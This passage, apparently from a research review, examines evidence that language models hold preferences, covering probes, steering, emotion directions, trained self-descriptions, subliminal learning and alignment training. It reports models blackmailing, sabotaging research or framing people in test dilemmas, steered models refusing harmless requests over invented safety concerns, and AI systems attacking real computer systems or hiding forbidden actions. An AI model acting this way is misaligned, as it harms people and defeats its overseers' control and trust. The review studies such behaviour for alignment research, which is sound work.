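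The reply rebuts the idea that the direction measures overall compliance, but it doesn't answer a narrower version of the objection. The researchers steered the text of a particular task, so the direction could mark that task as the appropriate one to choose. The evil character would then pick a harmless task because steering made it seem appropriate. For the default Assistant, liking a task is especially hard to separate from judging it appropriate, because post-training rewards the model for doing what an assistant should do.

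The same probe also scored true and false statements differently. This could be because an honest assistant values truth, but the same difference would appear if the probe measured how appropriate an answer is. Gilg and colleagues compare their work with *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), which found a single direction that controlled a Qwen model's judgments of value, sentiment and truth. A direction this general could represent approval or agreement more than preference.

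Research on factual answers shows how easily a probe can fail to separate two properties that usually occur together. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers. The probe now scored wrong answers as correct. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

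The results of steering on open questions fit both readings. Steering made the evil character's answers more evil but didn't make the Assistant's evil, as a direction for staying in character would. But strong steering also changed the Assistant in ways that don't look like more or less compliance. At one extreme, the Assistant refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns, and at the other, it turned down work as beneath it.

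Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions. One test would be to tell the default Assistant to pick the task it likes least. The chosen task should still get a low score if the probe measures liking, but its score should rise if the probe measures what is appropriate given the instruction.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic started from emotions, whereas Gilg and colleagues started from choices and looked for what predicted them. Sofroniew's team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions, then compared the average activations to get directions for 171 emotion concepts.

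According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similar emotions had similar representations, and the main differences corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Steering the model along these directions changed its preferences. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) summarizes the work and reports that the directions also predicted preferences without steering. Anthropic's researchers did not derive the directions from choices, so the link to preference can't be a by-product of searching for something that predicts choices.

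The link can still be interpreted in more than one way. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but its representations of the current speaker's emotion overlap with those for people described in stories. Steering towards joy may therefore lead the model to choose what a joyful character would choose.

An emotion can also change a choice without making either option seem better. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering Claude towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. Desperate people may do things they would otherwise reject, and it would be a mistake to infer that they had started to like those things.

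Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 open models that distinguished descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. When they steered a Qwen model along this direction and made the model choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. They interpret this more as a breakdown in the model's avoidance of harm than as an attempt to escape pain. A change in choice under steering therefore needs a further check, such as whether the model will also give up something else to get the option it now picks.

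### Pleasant states that leave no trace in the text

Berg and Kaiser tested whether a pleasant or unpleasant internal state affects later choices when the text stays the same. A model wrote about its experience in two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, spending six turns on each. It then reread the finished text, and during the passages about one zone, the researchers steered it along a direction running from states such as dread to states such as contentment. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model wanted to continue in.

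As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. The text was identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through these stored results. In five of seven models, more pleasant steering made the model clearly more likely to choose the zone. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in those models, so steering had not just made the zone more noticeable. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues found their preference vector, showed no robust effect.

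The experiment rules out an explanation based on visible words. But the researchers built the direction from passages about emotions, so adding it could work like an invisible description of the zone as pleasant or unpleasant. A model could learn from that description that the zone is pleasant without having enjoyed being there.

Another version of the experiment supports this reading. The researchers rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits. In a further test with two of the characters in one conversation, the model's predictions of what Sam would choose, though he had never been to either zone, shifted at least as much as its own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value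 attached to the zone, which applies to whoever is choosing.

One model, OLMo 2 32B, also had a tool that removed steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. In one of the negatively steered conversations, it used the tool and denied having any experiences in the same turn. It rarely used another tool that would bring about a pleasant state.

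Removing a negative state looks more like a preference about the model's own condition than choosing a zone does. However, the model could read what it wrote under steering, notice that its replies were becoming gloomy, and might reset itself to do its job properly. Researchers could remove this clue by having the model read fixed, neutral text under steering before offering it the tool.

### Whose preference, and how long it lasts

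The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering it observed in a user, while the directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. Tagliabue and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the pain as its own. But the direction also exists in base models, which have no default assistant, so it may represent the pain of whoever the model is writing as, much as the preference vector changes with the active character.

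A representation can also change while the same character keeps talking. After the opposite-day result, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that stayed accurate even on opposite day. They then had the model read a long conversation about AI consciousness. The probe's scores for questions on that subject still reversed, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. The reversal occurred even when another model had written the conversation. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

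These experiments concerned facts, so they don't show that preferences are equally unstable. Gilg and colleagues found that the default Assistant's preferences recur, since a probe trained on one set of its choices predicted its choices in an independent run. But they used short prompts, which can't show whether the preferences survive a long argument with a user. To test this, researchers could read the probe before, during and after such an argument, and offer the model the same choices each time. They could then repeat the choices in a new conversation to see whether any change had carried over.

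## Preferences put in by training

Researchers who question a model or read its activations usually have no independent record of what it prefers, so they can only compare one measurement with another. They can create such a record by training a preference into the model themselves. If they know a model has learned to favour risky bets, for example, they can check whether it describes itself as risk-seeking and how far the preference extends beyond the training examples.

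### Describing a trained tendency

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this approach in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it in words. For example, a model might learn to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, then be asked in a new conversation whether it is risk-seeking or cautious. The trained models' answers were fairly accurate.

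Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Besides risky choices, they trained models to write insecure code and to play a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word without using the word itself. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched their training:

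| What the model learned | Example of a question afterwards | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Insecure code | Is your code secure or insecure? | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | The same question | 56% |

These answers may not require self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. A constant push towards risk could make a model pick the risky lottery and also say "risk" when asked about its preferences. The word game fits this explanation less well, because the model had learned to avoid saying the word. Asking the trained model whether most people prefer risk would help test the explanation. If it says yes more often than before training, the push affects any answer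 about risk.

### Reporting exact weights

A one-word answer contains little information, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for numbers in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a value on a common scale and a random weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth picked the condo with the higher weighted total.

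Suppose only two attributes mattered, with a weight of 60 on ceiling height and −30 on floor area. A condo with values of 0.8 for ceiling height and 0.9 for floor area scores 48 − 27 = 21. A much smaller condo with a lower ceiling, with values of 0.5 and 0.1, scores 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth chooses the second.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character, but never showed them the intended weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute, and these reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

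The controls are good. Because the weights were random, the models could not infer them from common sense, and the original models' guesses correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, which were in other conversations. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. This is better than Yamin and colleagues found for self-reported costs in medical decisions, though they asked what the costs should be.

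Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give accurate reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The models may have become better at examining how they choose, or they may have learned how to use the scale, for example when to give a negative weight.

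The weights belong to Macbeth and the other characters, so a model that can hold 100 sets of them has not necessarily acquired any preference of its own. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all. Training on choices may only have produced a tendency to give matching descriptions. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides some older evidence for privileged self-knowledge. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and changed their predictions when their behaviour changed. But a model could predict its own answer by silently working it out first, without knowing why it gives that answer.

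### Avoiding something without being able to name it

A model can fail to report a trained preference accurately even when it acts on it reliably. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes that used substitutes, and another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. After training, both avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%.

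Both trained versions did worse than the original model when Agarwal asked which ingredients they would avoid but a traditional chef would use. The original named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients, the imitating version 0.16, and the rewarded version 0.07. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help.

The training seems to have made the models less likely to write these words in any context. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model included at least one of the five ingredients in 93% of dishes, but the trained versions did so in 36% and 14%. By contrast, a person who dislikes garlic still knows that chefs use it. Agarwal tried to teach the model this distinction by rewarding it for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's, but the model then included them almost everywhere.

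Agarwal concludes that the models could still access their constraints, because a model predicted its own use of each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy. But 81% of the recipes in that test contained garlic, which doesn't fit a model that left out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. The accuracy figure probably describes a model that had not learned the constraint, so it is weak evidence about models that had.

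*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions did follow their behaviour. Models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training described themselves as more harmful, and as less harmful after further training corrected the behaviour. The pattern was strong in models trained on trivia and weak in models trained on code, which often answered with irrelevant code. But a harmful model may call itself harmful because it gives alarming answers to most questions, in which case the description would be another example of the behaviour rather than a report on it.

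### Where untrained preferences come from

Researchers had not deliberately trained most of the preferences in earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues called many of their models' tastes emergent, but without base models they could not show when those tastes first appeared. Ajayi and colleagues did test a base model, but its low coherence score may be partly due to their stricter measure of coherence.

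Some leanings begin before post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied ten reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. Those built on Llama favoured language about agency (roughly, achievement and self-assertion), while those built on Gemma favoured language about communion (roughly, warmth and connection with others). The difference persisted when both kinds were trained on the same human judgments, and it was already visible in the word probabilities of the pretrained models they were built on. A company could therefore give its assistant a leaning that none of its human raters expressed.

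Post-training can also change opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, starting with the base models and continuing through post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points. Most of the rise happened in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became no more neutral, but the share of its answers that supported immigration rose by 15 points.

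Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat made the models neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, developers can unintentionally give a model the manner of an earlier chatbot. This makes it more plausible that the preference for contemplative writing, which Wang and colleagues found, also came from other models' text.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It usually changed the models' opinions only slightly, because the two replies in a pair tended to express similar values. When the researchers constructed pairs that differed in values, this stage could change opinions too.

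Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and trained base models on data in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They measured the result as

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. With 80 Democratic answers and 20 Republican ones, the agreement with Democrats is 0.8. If only 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the model has amplified the imbalance.

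All the models amplified imbalances on the questions their training covered. Amplification is expected when a model gives its most likely answer, since that turns a small majority into a unanimous one, but the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. It became much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

The opinions also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training had not covered, which memorised answers cannot explain. The model may have inferred from the examples that it was writing as a Democrat and answered the new questions accordingly. If so, the training selected a character that the base model could already play.

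Two models could also express the same opinions in a survey at the end of training but differ in how firmly they held them. In models trained in two stages, an intervention meant to override their opinions flipped 10% of answers if the models had been neutral before becoming Republican, but only 2% if they had been Republican from the first stage. The second group had seen more one-sided data, so the amount of that data may matter as much as what the models were trained on first.

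### A favourite animal passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described another way a model can acquire a preference, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was sometimes cats, although the number sequences contained no mention of animals.

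Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this preference can depend on a few words in the prompt. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences, with an opening instruction that told the model which assistant it was. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training:

| Assistant named in training | Named as Qwen in the test | Named as ChatGPT in the test | No instruction in the test |
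|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

The figures come from the settings that had the strongest effect when the two instructions matched. A student that almost always chose wolves as ChatGPT almost never did as Qwen. The researchers also removed most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching off what the student had learned only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

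This is a learned association that looks like a preference when tested with only one prompt. A survey that always used the matching instruction would show a strong and consistent preference for wolves. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. However, Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

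Other preferences may pass between models more robustly. Liu and colleagues report that student models picked up their teachers' political leanings from data that contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who trains on another model's output may therefore need to test for preferences that reading the text would not reveal.

### How far trained values spread

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers compared ways of training a model not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve a goal. Without extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases:

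| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It still worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's published principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the change of setting.

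In another experiment, training on documents about these principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had fallen back on what it learned from science fiction when its safety training didn't cover a situation.

The trained values still depended partly on a name. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI was not called Claude. Models trained on the documents also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. These results resemble the wolf experiment, though the values carried over between situations far better than the love of wolves did.

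OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, describes a less successful attempt. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. They then trained both to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training. The first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that were close to the documents. In realistic tests with tools, the two copies did not differ significantly from each other or from a copy trained on neither set.

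The missing safety training may explain some of the disagreement between the two companies' results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Documents may mainly affect what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI's copies were never trained on such examples.

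Despite these successes, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine its models' internal activity to understand misaligned behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape alignment. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of training can be narrow: training on dilemmas like those in their test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. They also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

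### Breadth as evidence

All of these dispositions came from training, so we can't use their origin to tell which ones are preferences. The love of wolves disappeared when the name changed, while training on advice changed what a model did with tools. How widely a disposition applies is therefore a better sign of a preference than whether someone put it there. Breadth is not sufficient, since the recipe models' avoidance of garlic extended too far, to what they said about other people's cooking. A preference should affect many kinds of behaviour, but only where the preferred outcome is at stake.

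Researchers could also use trained preferences to check whether existing tests are sensitive enough. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better essays for outcomes they ranked highly, which could mean either that the models had no such preference or that the test failed to detect one. A researcher could train a model to work harder for one charity across many kinds of task, leave essays out of the training, and then run the essay test. If the model's essays for that charity improved, the test can detect a trained preference that has spread to new tasks. If they didn't, the researcher would have to find out whether the preference had failed to spread or the test had missed it, for example by measuring the model's effort on other new tasks.
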